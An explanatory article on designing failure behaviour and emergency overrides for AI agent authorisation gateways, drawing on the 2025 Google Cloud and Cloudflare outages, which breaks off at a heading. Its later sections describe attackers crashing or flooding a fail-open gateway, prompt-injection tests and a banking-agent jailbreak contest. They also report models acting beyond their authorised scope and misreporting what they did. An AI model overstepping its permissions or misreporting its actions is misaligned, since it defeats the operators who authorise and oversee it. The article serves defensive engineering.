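# What AI agent authorisation services should do when they fail, and how to design emergency overrides

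## How AI agents are authorised and how the check can fail

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or move money. Organisations that run agents increasingly check these calls before they go through. A shared *authorisation service* decides whether the agent may perform the action, and an *enforcement point*, often a network gateway, holds the action until it receives the decision, then allows or blocks it. Like any software, the service sometimes crashes, slows down or loads a broken file, so someone has to decide in advance what the enforcement point should do with a request when no answer arrives.

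When the authorisation service fails, the enforcement point has four main options. It can refuse the action (*failing closed*), allow it (*failing open*), or keep deciding from the last policy or data known to be valid (*failing stale*). Or it can refuse by default while people hold an *emergency override* (also known as break-glass access), which is a prepared, restricted and recorded way to permit what the normal rules or the failed service would refuse. The choice depends on whether a wrong refusal or a wrong permission does more harm, and on whether an override would work during the outage and stay rare afterwards.

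### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a $500 refund. The language model proposes a structured call containing the name of a tool, such as `process_refund`, and the amount as an argument. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's choice of tool is an input to the authorisation decision and cannot replace it.

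The Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds almost exactly this case. A gateway intercepts the call and passes it to a policy engine, which acts as the authorisation service. The engine has one rule, written in the policy language Cedar, that permits refunds under $1,000. It allows a $500 request through to the function that pays the refund and denies a $2,000 request. Both decisions go into a log.

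A real deployment needs more than this at every step, starting with identity. The gateway has to identify the calling agent and the user it acts for, using better evidence than the agent's own claim. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) identifies the current user from the last cryptographically verified message in the session, and the software running the agent has to attach that message's identifier to every tool call.

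The gateway then has to send a request that the authorisation service can process. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines a request with a subject, an action and a resource, plus optional context. (It uses the older names *policy enforcement point*, or PEP, for the enforcement point and *policy decision point*, or PDP, for the authorisation service.) The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* gives a sample mapping for tool calls that would suit the refund well. The mapping takes the subject from the caller's login token, the action from the tool's name, and the resource from the customer number among the call's parameters. *Authorization API 1.0* became final in January 2026, but the document that fixes this mapping for agent tools is still a draft, according to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page.

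A policy rule can only use the facts supplied to it. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the sample rule lets one user, John, issue refunds below $500. (The accompanying text puts the limit at $500 or less, but the code would refuse a refund of exactly $500.) The rule uses John's username and the amount, and few other facts are available because AWS's schema reference restricts context to the tool's own input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for much more, including a record of who delegated the task and whether the instruction came from that person or from content the agent had retrieved, such as a customer's email containing the line "refund this in full". It also adds a third possible decision, review, which sends a lawful but consequential action to a human.

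If the call is authorised, the gateway can forward it. An optional part of *aiAuthZ* fetches the credential for the downstream system only after authorisation. This is a way to avoid *standing access*, a privilege that stays active even when no one is using it. The payment system should still run its own checks because the gateway is an additional layer, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) stresses. Finally, some component has to record who asked for what and what the decision was.

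*Authentication* establishes who is calling, and *authorisation* determines whether that caller may do what it requests. AWS's tutorial shows the difference because it switches authentication off for simplicity. The gateway cannot identify the sender, but it still blocks the $2,000 refund. In practice, it is more common for an agent with a valid login to request something outside its remit.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard through which many agents find and call tools. Its *Authorization* specification (2026) assigns error code 401 to an invalid or expired token and 403 to insufficient permission. But authorisation is optional in MCP, and where developers use it, it uses *scopes*, which are broad labels such as `files:write`. Such a label does not distinguish a $500 refund from a $2,000 one, which is why there is a finer check at the tool call.

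### Why deny by default can still fail open

*Deny by default* is a rule within the policy that refuses any request the policy does not expressly permit. Cedar, for example, allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. This works only when the engine is running, has loaded its rules and returns a result. Failing closed means refusing the request when the engine returns no result.

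*Before the Tool Call* (2026) writes the check as a function,

$$\text{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \to (D, L)$$

where *T* is the tool call, *P* the agent's "passport" (its identity, capabilities and limits), Π the set of policies, *D* one of allow, deny or escalate, and *L* a signed log entry. Its fail-closed condition is that *D* must be deny if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policies are unavailable. Strictly, that covers only the cases where the function runs. If the machine that evaluates it has crashed there is no *D* at all. What protects the shop then is a separate condition on the same list, that the tool call cannot execute unless *D* is allow.

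The difference between those two conditions can come down to one line of code. Under the OpenID standard, a refusal travels as a *successful* response: status 200, the web's code for success, with a body containing `"decision": false`. Error codes such as 500 report trouble with the request or its processing, and Gazitt and colleagues are explicit that they have nothing to do with the decision. Now imagine a developer who writes the gateway like this:

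```
if response.decision == false: block the call
otherwise: forward the call
```

A gateway that blocks a request only when `decision == false` passes every test the developer runs while the authorisation service is up. When the service breaks and returns a 500 with an error message instead of a decision, nothing in the message equals false, so the gateway lets a $2,000 refund through. The policy is deny by default, but it has no effect because nothing evaluates it. A gateway that forwards a request only when `decision == true` behaves the same while the service is up and refuses the refund when the service fails.

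Operators can also choose to allow requests when the check fails, and some gateways offer this as a setting. Google's chapter on resilient systems explains that if access lists fail to load, a system built for availability assumes "allow all" and one built for security assumes "deny all". A milder gap can arise without any failure. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends first running a new policy in a log-only mode, which evaluates live requests without enforcing the results. This is sensible as a trial, but a gateway left in that mode blocks no requests, even if its policy is to deny by default.

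### Doors and circuit breakers

The terms *fail-safe* and *fail-secure* come from electric door locks. When the power goes out, a fail-safe lock releases so that people can get out of a burning building, while a fail-secure lock stays locked to protect whatever is in the room. Google's chapter uses the same distinction, and calls failing open "safe" and failing closed "secure".

"Safe" is a poor guide when applied to agents. The unlocked door is safe because people behind it need to leave, but most people would say the safe thing to do with an unchecked refund is to hold it. The terms "open" and "closed" at least describe what happens to the request.

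"Open" has the opposite meaning when it describes a circuit breaker. An open electrical circuit has a gap in it and carries no current, so an open circuit breaker has stopped the flow. Similarly, a software circuit breaker counts failed calls to a struggling service and opens when the count passes a threshold, which stops further calls from getting through. If such a breaker sits between a gateway and its authorisation service, an engineer can truthfully report that the breaker opened and the gateway failed open, meaning that the breaker blocked requests to the authorisation service while the gateway kept allowing refunds.

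### What reaches the enforcement point

"The authorisation service failed" covers several different events, and they do not look alike from the gateway.

- In a timeout, nothing arrives before the deadline. The gateway cannot tell a dead service from an overloaded one that would have returned a refusal a second later.
- After a crash, the network usually rejects the connection at once, or a server in front of the dead one returns a 500-type error. This is quicker and less ambiguous than a timeout, but it still contains no decision.
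- An unreadable policy may produce an error as well. It may also leave the service running with no rules loaded, in which case a Cedar-style engine denies everything and the gateway receives a stream of well-formed refusals. A half-loaded policy is worse. If the `permit` for refunds loads and the `forbid` for accounts under fraud investigation does not, the gateway receives a well-formed allow.
- With missing identity data, much depends on which piece is missing. If the gateway leaves out a required field, the OpenID standard makes the service return a 400, "Bad Request". Group memberships and similar attributes are optional, though, so the service evaluates the request without them. AWS's rule for John first tests whether the caller has a username attached; without one the rule does not match, and John gets an ordinary denial.
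- Expired keys can break either of two connections. If the agent's token has expired, an MCP server has to return a 401. If the gateway's own credential for the authorisation service has expired, the gateway also gets a 401, but this one concerns the gateway's login and carries no verdict on the refund. An expired encryption certificate normally ends the connection before any code comes back.
- When the log is down, the gateway may be holding a valid allow that it cannot record. *Bounded Agents* requires a denial here: if the evidence store is unreachable, the action does not proceed. A full disk can then stop every refund in the shop while the policy engine is in perfect health.

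Some of these failures give the gateway an error or no response, while others give it a decision. A rule about failing open or closed applies only when there is an error or no response. When John's username goes missing, the gateway still receives a decision and follows it, whatever its failure setting.

The same thing happens when the authorisation service is running but something it depends on is down. The Coder Cafe, a newsletter by a Google engineer, describes a service that must approve every machine reboot and rejects requests when one of its critical data sources is unavailable. The service is failing closed, and the caller would have trouble telling this from a refusal made after a full check unless the service gave a reason. The newsletter therefore recommends that fail-closed systems signal clearly why they rejected a request. AWS's guidance recommends an alarm on sudden spikes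 in authorisation failures, which is cruder but probably catches more problems.

The agent also needs to be told what happened to its request. *aiAuthZ* returns a denial as a protocol error so that the software running the agent cannot mistake it for the tool's result. Otherwise, the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way. When a request needs human review, the reviewer may not reply, for example because they are asleep. AWS advises an escalation path for that case, so that a missing reply does not block a legitimate action unnoticed.

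### Why the checks are moving to one place

A failed permission check matters much more when many tools share it than when each tool has its own. Agents encourage sharing, partly because of the number of tools and calls involved. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls within seconds, as one agent hands work to another. People can't approve calls individually at that rate, and tracing a harmful result back to its cause requires logs that share an identifier across all the agents involved.

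An *agent gateway* is a layer between the agents and everything they call. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places it in front of all tool servers and other agents, and optionally the models as well. For each call, the gateway sends details of the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine. It also logs calls and limits their rate. This lets administrators write the rules once, without modifying the agents.

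Logins are centralising for similar reasons. In the standard Model Context Protocol (MCP), each employee authorises each tool server separately, and when someone leaves, the company has to withdraw access service by service. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the protocol, hands the decision to the company's *identity provider*, the system behind its single sign-on. Carleton (2026) declared the extension stable on June 18, 2026, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on the protocol's blog. The announcement names Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear among the servers. Posta, Pathan and Kobler report in *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* that an open-source agent gateway has added it too. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for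 MCP connectors*, every user used to have to authorise a connector after an administrator enabled it; users now inherit access from the groups and roles they already have, though this is still opt-in.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how an agent gets access to a tool server. After the employee logs in, the agent's client software requests an ID-JAG, a signed token with an expiry date, from the identity provider. The identity provider checks the request against company policy and, if it approves, issues the ID-JAG. The client sends this to the tool server's own authorisation server, which checks the signature, intended recipient and expiry date, then issues an access token in exchange. The client can then use the access token to call tools any number of times without involving the identity provider again.

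Outages will probably take effect at different speeds under the two kinds of centralisation. If a gateway consults its policy engine on every call, an outage of the engine affects the next refund. If the identity provider goes down, clients that already hold tokens can keep working until those expire, but clients without tokens can't get access. The drawback of relying on existing tokens is *revocation delay*, the time between withdrawing a permission and the moment it stops working everywhere. The protocol's documentation says that revocation at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. That is plausible for new tokens, but harder to reconcile with the documented flow for a token issued a minute earlier, unless the tool server makes some further check. The same trade-off applies to a *grant*, a signed, time-limited statement of what an agent may do. An enforcement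 point can check a grant without calling the authorisation service, so the grant keeps working through an outage, but it can also keep working for a while after someone has withdrawn the permission.

*Bounded Agents* describes it as a strength that agents can act only through its gateway, because they cannot bypass it. This also makes the gateway a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it.

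## What one failed authorisation service does to the systems behind it

On June 12, 2025, the system that checks requests to Google Cloud crashed, and services around the world had trouble for about three hours. The same day, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, lost access to the store that held its login rules and refused every login that depended on a person's identity. AI agents caused neither outage, but both companies published detailed accounts, and any plan for a failed authorisation service has to cope with failures like these.

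### Google Cloud

Programs use Google Cloud through *APIs*, the interfaces by which one piece of software calls another. A system called Service Control checks whether each call is permitted and within the customer's quota (how much of a service the customer may use). Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads policies from a database in that region. But Google replicates the policy data to every region almost instantly, so all the copies work from the same records.

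Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report, which traces the crash to a new kind of quota check that engineers had added to Service Control two weeks earlier, on May 29. They released the code region by region so that any fault would show up in one place first. No fault showed up, because the new code ran only when a particular kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, an automated update inserted such a policy with some fields left blank by mistake, and the policy reached every region within seconds. The new code had no instructions for handling a missing value, so it crashed. In every region, Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

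Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the new code to a land mine that nobody stepped on during the rollout. He also doubts Google's claim that it would have caught the problem in staging if it had put the code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns new code on for a few users at a time. He asks how, given that the code ran in production for two weeks without trouble. His question is fair, because a flag limits the damage only if the bad record arrives while the flag is still off for most users.

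Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. A "red button" that switched off the faulty check was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40. But according to the shorter report that Google (2025) posted that night, recovery took until 12:48 p.m. in every region but one, two hours after the start, and the incident ended at 1:49 p.m. Based on those times, roughly three-quarters of the outage came after the fix had reached every region.

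The slowest region to recover was us-central1 in Iowa, one of Google's larger regions. As Service Control's tasks restarted there, they all went to the same policy database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to hold back the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. The region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, and some products took longer. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives 6:18 p.m. as the end time in Google's full report, more than seven hours after the first crashes.

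Google lists more than 70 affected cloud products, including its identity, encryption-key and logging services and the Gemini API. It also lists Gmail, Calendar and Meet. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, warned its own users that online orders and payments might not go through. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* names OpenAI, Shopify and Mailchimp among the companies hit. CNN (2025) reports that complaints on Downdetector, a site where the public reports faults, peaked at about 46,000 for Spotify and 14,000 for Google Cloud. These counts are a rough guide at best, since CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* (2025) records some 6,000 complaints about Amazon Web Services, whose status page showed no issues.

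Rented servers and data streams that were already running kept going. The outage affected new API requests, which Service Control had to check, including authorised requests from customers well within their quotas. The refusals seem to have been an unintended result of the crash, since Google has promised to rebuild Service Control so that it fails open.

From outside, the failure took several forms. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes identical requests that the company sent to Fitbit from different parts of the world. Some timed out, some returned a 503 ("service unavailable") and some succeeded. Spotify's servers returned 401s, the code for a bad login, throughout. But ThousandEyes saw no login screens and concluded that some copies of Service Control had read the blank fields as "no permissions". This is an inference, and Google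 describes only crashes. If ThousandEyes is right, some callers received what looked like a valid refusal, which no failure setting would have caught.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare's outage began at 17:52 UTC by its own account, three minutes after the start time in Google's shorter report. Many Cloudflare products keep their settings and login data in Workers KV, a *key-value store*, which is a simple database that returns the value saved under a given name. Workers KV holds recently used values in data centres around the world, but the master copy was in a central store that ran partly on another company's cloud, and that central store failed. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that 90.22% of requests to Workers KV failed. Most of the requests that succeeded were for values that a nearby data centre already held. Hartman and Desai give the duration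 as 2 hours and 28 minutes, but their timeline runs to 20:28 UTC, which makes it 2 hours and 36 minutes.

Cloudflare Access decides whether an employee may open one of their company's internal applications. It gets the company's rules and the employee's identity from a data store called Workers KV. When Workers KV went down, Access refused every identity-based login, as Cloudflare had designed it to. Gateway, which filters employees' internet traffic, also failed closed so that traffic couldn't bypass the company's rules.

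Programs could still log in to Access with service tokens (secrets that a program presents instead of a person's login) or certificates, and rules based on the caller's network address kept working. Hartman and Desai don't explain why, but none of these methods requires the service to look up a person. An agent with its own certificate might therefore have got through on June 12, when an agent using an employee's login would not.

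The effect also depended on whether a client already held a valid token. Users with active sessions could still make authenticated DNS queries (lookups that turn a site's name into an address), while users who needed a new token could not. But Gateway's proxy had to evaluate policy on live traffic, so it disrupted even open sessions.

The AI products failed without any fault in the models. Every request to Workers AI, which runs models on Cloudflare's network, failed for the whole outage because Workers AI gets its configuration and routing from Workers KV. AI Gateway, a layer between applications and the models they call, had errors on up to 97% of requests for much the same reason. AutoRAG, which uses models to search a customer's documents, went down because it calls Workers AI. AutoRAG therefore depended on the outside cloud provider through Workers AI and Workers KV, which a customer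 would have had little reason to suspect.

The outage also broke logging. Access can record the commands that engineers type in remote sessions, but during the outage, sessions that were already open failed to save those records. Under the rule in *Bounded Agents*, those commands shouldn't have run, because an action may not proceed if the log is unreachable.

Cloudflare's engineers tried to design a fallback during the outage, but two and a half hours was too short, even for people who knew the system well. At 18:43 they began looking at how to move Access to a different store, and at 19:09 the Gateway team started work on relaxing the rules that needed identity data. They were still working on a replacement store at 19:45. Services began to recover at 20:23 because the original store came back.

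Cloudflare had a fallback until a few months before the outage. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Workers KV used to write every value to two outside storage providers. Keeping the two consistent was a constant burden, and one of them was unreliable, so in early 2025 Cloudflare switched to a single provider while it built its own storage. It knew this was riskier and meant it to be temporary. After the outage it couldn't simply switch the old provider back on, because the infrastructure for running two was gone and the code was out of date.

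The outside provider was almost certainly Google, though neither of Cloudflare's engineering posts names it. The best evidence is that a Cloudflare spokesperson told CNN and CRN that day, "This is a Google Cloud outage." The times also fit. It is less clear how one failure caused the other. ThousandEyes mentions trouble with "service-to-service permissions for Cloudflare", which would mean that Google's crashed check stopped Workers KV from reading its own data. That is plausible, but ThousandEyes presents measurements only for Spotify and Fitbit, and neither Google's nor Cloudflare's incident report confirms it.

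### What an availability figure allows

Suppliers usually state reliability as *availability*, the share of time a service works. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for 8.8 hours a year. The table compares three common targets with an outage as long as Cloudflare's.

| Availability | Downtime allowed per year | Allowance used by one outage of 148 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 28% of one year's |
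| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 2.8 years' |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 28 years' |

A company that promises 99.99% availability and has one such afternoon would need nearly three years without any more downtime to bring its average back to that level. The yearly figure also doesn't show how the downtime is spread. A service that is down for a minute and a half every day and one that is down for a whole working day once a year both have about 99.9% availability. Retries would handle most of the short interruptions, but not the lost day.

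Availability gets worse when a request needs several services at once. The $500 refund might need the gateway, the authorisation service, the identity provider, the log and the payment system. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are up for

$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995$$

of the time, or 99.5%. That is about 44 hours of downtime a year, five times the figure for any one of them. A company that adds a central check to a working system therefore makes the system slightly less available, even if the check is as reliable as everything else.

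Multiplying availabilities assumes that services fail independently, and Cloudflare's products didn't. Failing together improves the yearly figure. If five services, each 99.9% available, all fail in the same hours because they share a store, their combined availability is close to 99.9% rather than 99.5%. But during the outage everything is down at once, and nothing is left to work around it with.

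### Why a second copy may not help

The usual remedy for an unreliable service is to run two copies and use whichever is working. If one copy has availability *a*, it is down for 1 − *a* of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down for (1 − *a*)² of the time, so at least one is up for

$$1-(1-a)^2$$

of it. With *a* at 99.9% this comes to 99.9999%, or 32 seconds of downtime a year instead of 8.8 hours.

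The result depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Suppose that one-tenth of each copy's downtime has a cause that hits both copies, such as a bad policy record. These shared causes alone take the pair down for 0.01% of the time, which raises yearly downtime from 32 seconds to 53 minutes. If all the downtime comes from shared causes, it is back to 8.8 hours and the second copy makes no difference. This is called *correlated failure*, and past a certain point the only way to reduce downtime is to remove what the copies have in common.

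Google had far more than two copies of Service Control. By the formula, even ten independent copies with 99.9% availability would all be down at once for only one part in 10³⁰ of the time. Google's copies all went down on June 12 because they ran the same code and read the same blank fields, so any additional copies would have crashed too.

Google had a very clear case of the same problem in London in October 2026. According to the incident report from Google Cloud (2026), a cable fault cut the power to a data centre while one of its two main feeds was disconnected for repairs. Two controllers, one active and one standby, were supposed to start the generators, but they ran identical logic and read the same sensors. Those sensors were on the wrong side of an open breaker and still showed live voltage, so neither controller started the generators. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the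 main disruption lasted just over six hours.

ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card for several hours. It also quotes Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asking how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main supplier. The same question applies to an authorisation service's policy database, identity provider and signing keys.

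In Cloudflare's new design, Workers KV again writes each value to two separate storage systems, so it should survive the loss of either. Robinson and Trautmann also describe a process that looks for differences between the two and copies the newer value over the older one. This helps when one system has missed an update, but the second copy doesn't protect against a broken policy, because the process would copy that to both systems too.

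Cloudflare went down again in November 2025, and the trigger was again automatically generated data. A file for managing threatening traffic grew beyond its expected size and crashed the software that handles traffic for several services, a spokesperson told Axios (2025). Hochstein has long conjectured that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents involve either a manual fix for a smaller problem or odd behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. He wasn't sure that the Google outage qualified. If parts meant for protection in general also count, the conjecture fits all of these cases reasonably well, since the parts that failed were a quota check, a threat file and a generator controller. An authorisation service is also there for protection, but that doesn't make it less likely to break.

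Sending a new policy to a few regions first, and waiting before sending it to the rest, makes the copies less alike. Google has promised to do this with its global data. Hochstein wonders what the drawbacks will be, and whether regions holding different data will cause some future outage. For permissions, a more immediate drawback is that revocation takes longer. If a new policy takes an hour to reach every region, so does the withdrawal of an agent's access, unless withdrawals travel by a faster route. That route would need its own protection against bad data.

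### Retries and restarts

Most of Google's outage came after the fix. To see how that can happen, suppose a company has 3,000 agents and an authorisation service that can answer 1,000 checks a second, which is plenty on a normal day. The service crashes, and each agent retries once a second. When the service comes back, it receives 3,000 requests a second. It falls behind, requests time out, the agents retry, and the service may well go down again even though the original fault has been fixed.

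The standard fix is *randomised exponential backoff*. After each failure the caller doubles its waiting time, to two seconds, then four, then eight. Once the agents in the example are waiting 64 seconds between attempts, they send about 47 requests a second on average, which the service can easily handle. Randomising the waits prevents agents that failed at the same moment from all returning at the same moment, which would produce 3,000 requests in one second and then none for a minute. However, some agents sit idle for up to a minute after the service has recovered.

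Google admits that Service Control lacked this protection. The crowd was Service Control's own restarting tasks, so well-behaved customers would not have prevented it. Hochstein adds that a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal operation, and that its behaviour during recovery is very hard to test.

Cloudflare had two surges in load. During the outage, the software on customers' devices kept trying to register, which put extra load on several of Cloudflare's locations. Automatic systems moved ordinary web traffic elsewhere, but not all of it moved as expected. Some visitors to websites served from São Paulo, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Raleigh may therefore have had slow pages or errors, though those websites had nothing to do with the failed logins. At 19:32, while the storage was still down, engineers started deliberately dropping identity requests to take load off Workers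 KV. When the storage returned, a surge of services refilling their local copies ran into rate limits. Hartman and Desai say that Cloudflare is now building tools to bring its data back in stages, and that Access is among the dependencies it most wants to restore safely.

### When agents and repair tools share the service

A person who sees an error page will often do something else. An agent usually has instructions to finish its task, and its software may retry within milliseconds. The agent may also try another tool that leads to the same gateway. The authorisation service is then likely to receive the most requests when it is least able to handle them.

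An outage can also affect surprisingly many decisions. If 2,000 agents each make ten checked calls a minute, a 148-minute outage affects almost three million calls. A setting that someone chose months earlier determines whether they are all refused or allowed. Refusing them leaves many tasks half done, for instance with the customer refunded but the order still marked as paid. Allowing them means that they all go through without a policy check.

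Google Cloud describes an incident in February 2026 that is closer to this situation than the two outages of June 2025. All of Google's Gemini models rely on a single safety-filtering service. A configuration change disrupted that service, and for just under two hours customers in the United States and on the global endpoint saw more errors than usual across every Gemini model on the platform, although the models were not at fault. Many of these customers received error code 429, which normally means that a program has sent too many requests. The incident also affected the AI agent that handles Google Cloud support, so customers who turned to it for help could run into the same failure.

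An outage often disables the tools needed to repair it. The crash on June 12 took down Google's public status page, and the company needed about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. At Cloudflare, all three ways of logging in to the customer dashboard failed, each because of a different broken dependency. An emergency override for WARP, Cloudflare's device software, failed too. Customers who deployed their code with Workers Builds couldn't ship a fix, because the build system was behind Access. Cloudflare's main API still worked, which would have helped customers who had scripts ready.

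Companies are likely to give agents some of this repair work, and they can easily make the repair depend on the service that failed. Suppose a bad policy has crashed the authorisation service and an agent proposes to restore yesterday's version. Restoring a policy is a powerful action, so the gateway checks with the authorisation service whether the agent may do it. The service is down, so a gateway that fails closed blocks the repair along with everything else. Staff at the London data centre had a similar problem with their power equipment. When the generators didn't start, staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the command went through the same controllers, which blocked it because they still detected live voltage. The staff had to switch the site to a standby supply, and the batteries were already flat by the time the power returned.

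## The case for refusing when no decision can be made

An authorisation service that refuses everything while it is down can stop all of a company's agents, including any that would repair it. The two main arguments for refusing anyway are that staff and customers notice a wrong refusal but often miss a wrong permission, and that a gateway allowing requests during a failure gives attackers a reason to cause one.

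### Mistakes that people notice

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how computers can protect stored information from unauthorised use or modification. One of its eight design principles is *fail-safe defaults*, an older name for deny by default. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *CSE 127*, for a university computer security course.

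Saltzer and Schroeder argue that mistakes in a list of permissions tend to refuse access, which is safe because people soon detect them, while mistakes in a list of prohibitions tend to allow access and may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose a shop gives its support agent a new tool that issues gift cards, and an engineer forgets to update the policy. If the policy is a list of permissions, the agent can't issue gift cards, and staff find out the first time a customer asks for one. If it is a list of prohibitions, the agent can issue gift cards of any value, and nobody has a reason to check because everything appears to work. Authensor, which makes authorisation software for agents, adds that a list of prohibitions has to name every dangerous action in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose language model.

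Strictly, this argument supports deny by default, not failing closed, but it carries over fairly well because refusals are still easier to notice than permissions during an outage. If a gateway fails closed, refunds stall and people complain within minutes, whereas if it fails open, refunds go through as usual and only a monitoring alert shows that anything is wrong. Another of the 1975 principles, *complete mediation*, applies more directly to outages. It requires the system to check every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.

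The gateway in *aiAuthZ*, for example, can fail in a way that nobody would report. It records each message's one-time number in a store to stop an attacker from resending a captured message. If an operator runs several copies of the gateway and forgets to give them a shared store, a message that one copy has already seen looks new to the others, and they accept it.

The 1975 argument has two weak points. First, quick detection depends on a person waiting for the result. A customer will chase a missing refund, but an agent that tidies a database overnight may be refused, try something else and report the task as finished. Second, calling a refusal "safe" assumes that it leaves things no worse than before. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, points out that nearly all of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples concern access to information,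 where this is usually true, but some physical processes are dangerous to leave without control.

### Causing the outage on purpose

Availability figures only account for accidental outages. If a service is up 99.9% of the time and its gateway fails open, a forbidden request sent at a random moment has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through, but someone who can crash the service at will can get through every time. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that sophisticated users of most systems knew at least one way to crash them. In their day, a crash mainly locked other people out. When the gateway fails open, a crash also lets the attacker's forbidden requests through.

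The attacker may not need to crash the service. Flooding it until it misses the gateway's deadline can be enough, as can sending a request that the policy engine can't parse. The attacker can also keep trying until an outage happens. Suppose a hijacked agent asks for the same forbidden $2,000 refund once a minute. A gateway that fails open pays it during the first outage that lasts longer than a minute, while one that fails closed never pays it. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can do the same by accident if its software retries refused calls.

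*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) lists flooding the authorisation service among an attacker's likely aims. The closest thing to evidence that people try to confuse the service comes from *Before the Tool Call*, which reports on a public contest to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. The policy engine refused 2,419 requests, including 173 that it couldn't evaluate because fields were missing or had the wrong type. The paper describes these failures as consistent with deliberate sabotage but doesn't establish how many were deliberate. An engine that allowed requests it couldn't evaluate would have let all 173 past that check.

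Failing closed doesn't prevent a flood of requests, but it limits what the attacker gains to an outage. Rate limits may not help much either. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* counts only the calls it allows, so that an attacker can't use up a workspace's quota with rejected requests. This is sensible, but it means the limits don't stop a flood of forbidden requests.

### What agents add

Fatmi's main worry is that agents propose actions faster than people can review them. His prototype made 7,800 decisions a minute with a single worker. If a gateway with that load failed open for five minutes, it would let through 39,000 unchecked actions, quite possibly before an engineer had read the alert.

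Agents also follow instructions hidden in the content they read, and some models are much worse than others at resisting them. *aiAuthZ* tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each, and counted a model as failing a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any run. Among the models that completed all eight, the best refused every attack and the worst refused three. The most expensive model refused four. In another experiment, the paper buried an instruction to send data outside the company in the middle of a harmless log. Five models each read the log at four lengths, and they followed the instruction in 12 of the 20 combinations. One model refused when the log was short and complied at every greater length.

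The banking contest gives a rough idea of what happens when a gateway fails open or closed, although the policy engine was running in both of the tiers compared here. The easiest tier resembles failing open. Its policy allowed almost everything, so the model was practically the only defence, and participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The hardest tier resembles failing closed. Its policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, and none of 879 attempts succeeded.

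The comparison has problems. Participants chose their own tiers, and the paper's author founded the company that makes the product. The paper also contradicts itself about the hardest tier, since another passage describes its policy as permitting transfers to approved recipients. If the policy permitted nothing, the zero shows that nobody got around the engine, but honest customers couldn't have made transfers either.

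A few minutes without a check would matter less if models reliably did only what they were authorised to do, but OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, suggests that this isn't yet safe to assume. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report of September 28, says that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which would make it harder to clean up after a period of unchecked actions, especially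 if the log was down too.

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A refused tool call is an obstacle, so training agents to persist may well make them worse at accepting refusals.

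These accounts don't include how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, but figures are available for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity tasks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack on outside software suppliers. In some tests it did so after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless, or because nobody had expressly forbidden it, as if the list of permitted actions were a list of forbidden ones. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and the model may have recognised the simulation, so 29.2% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

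### Faramesh

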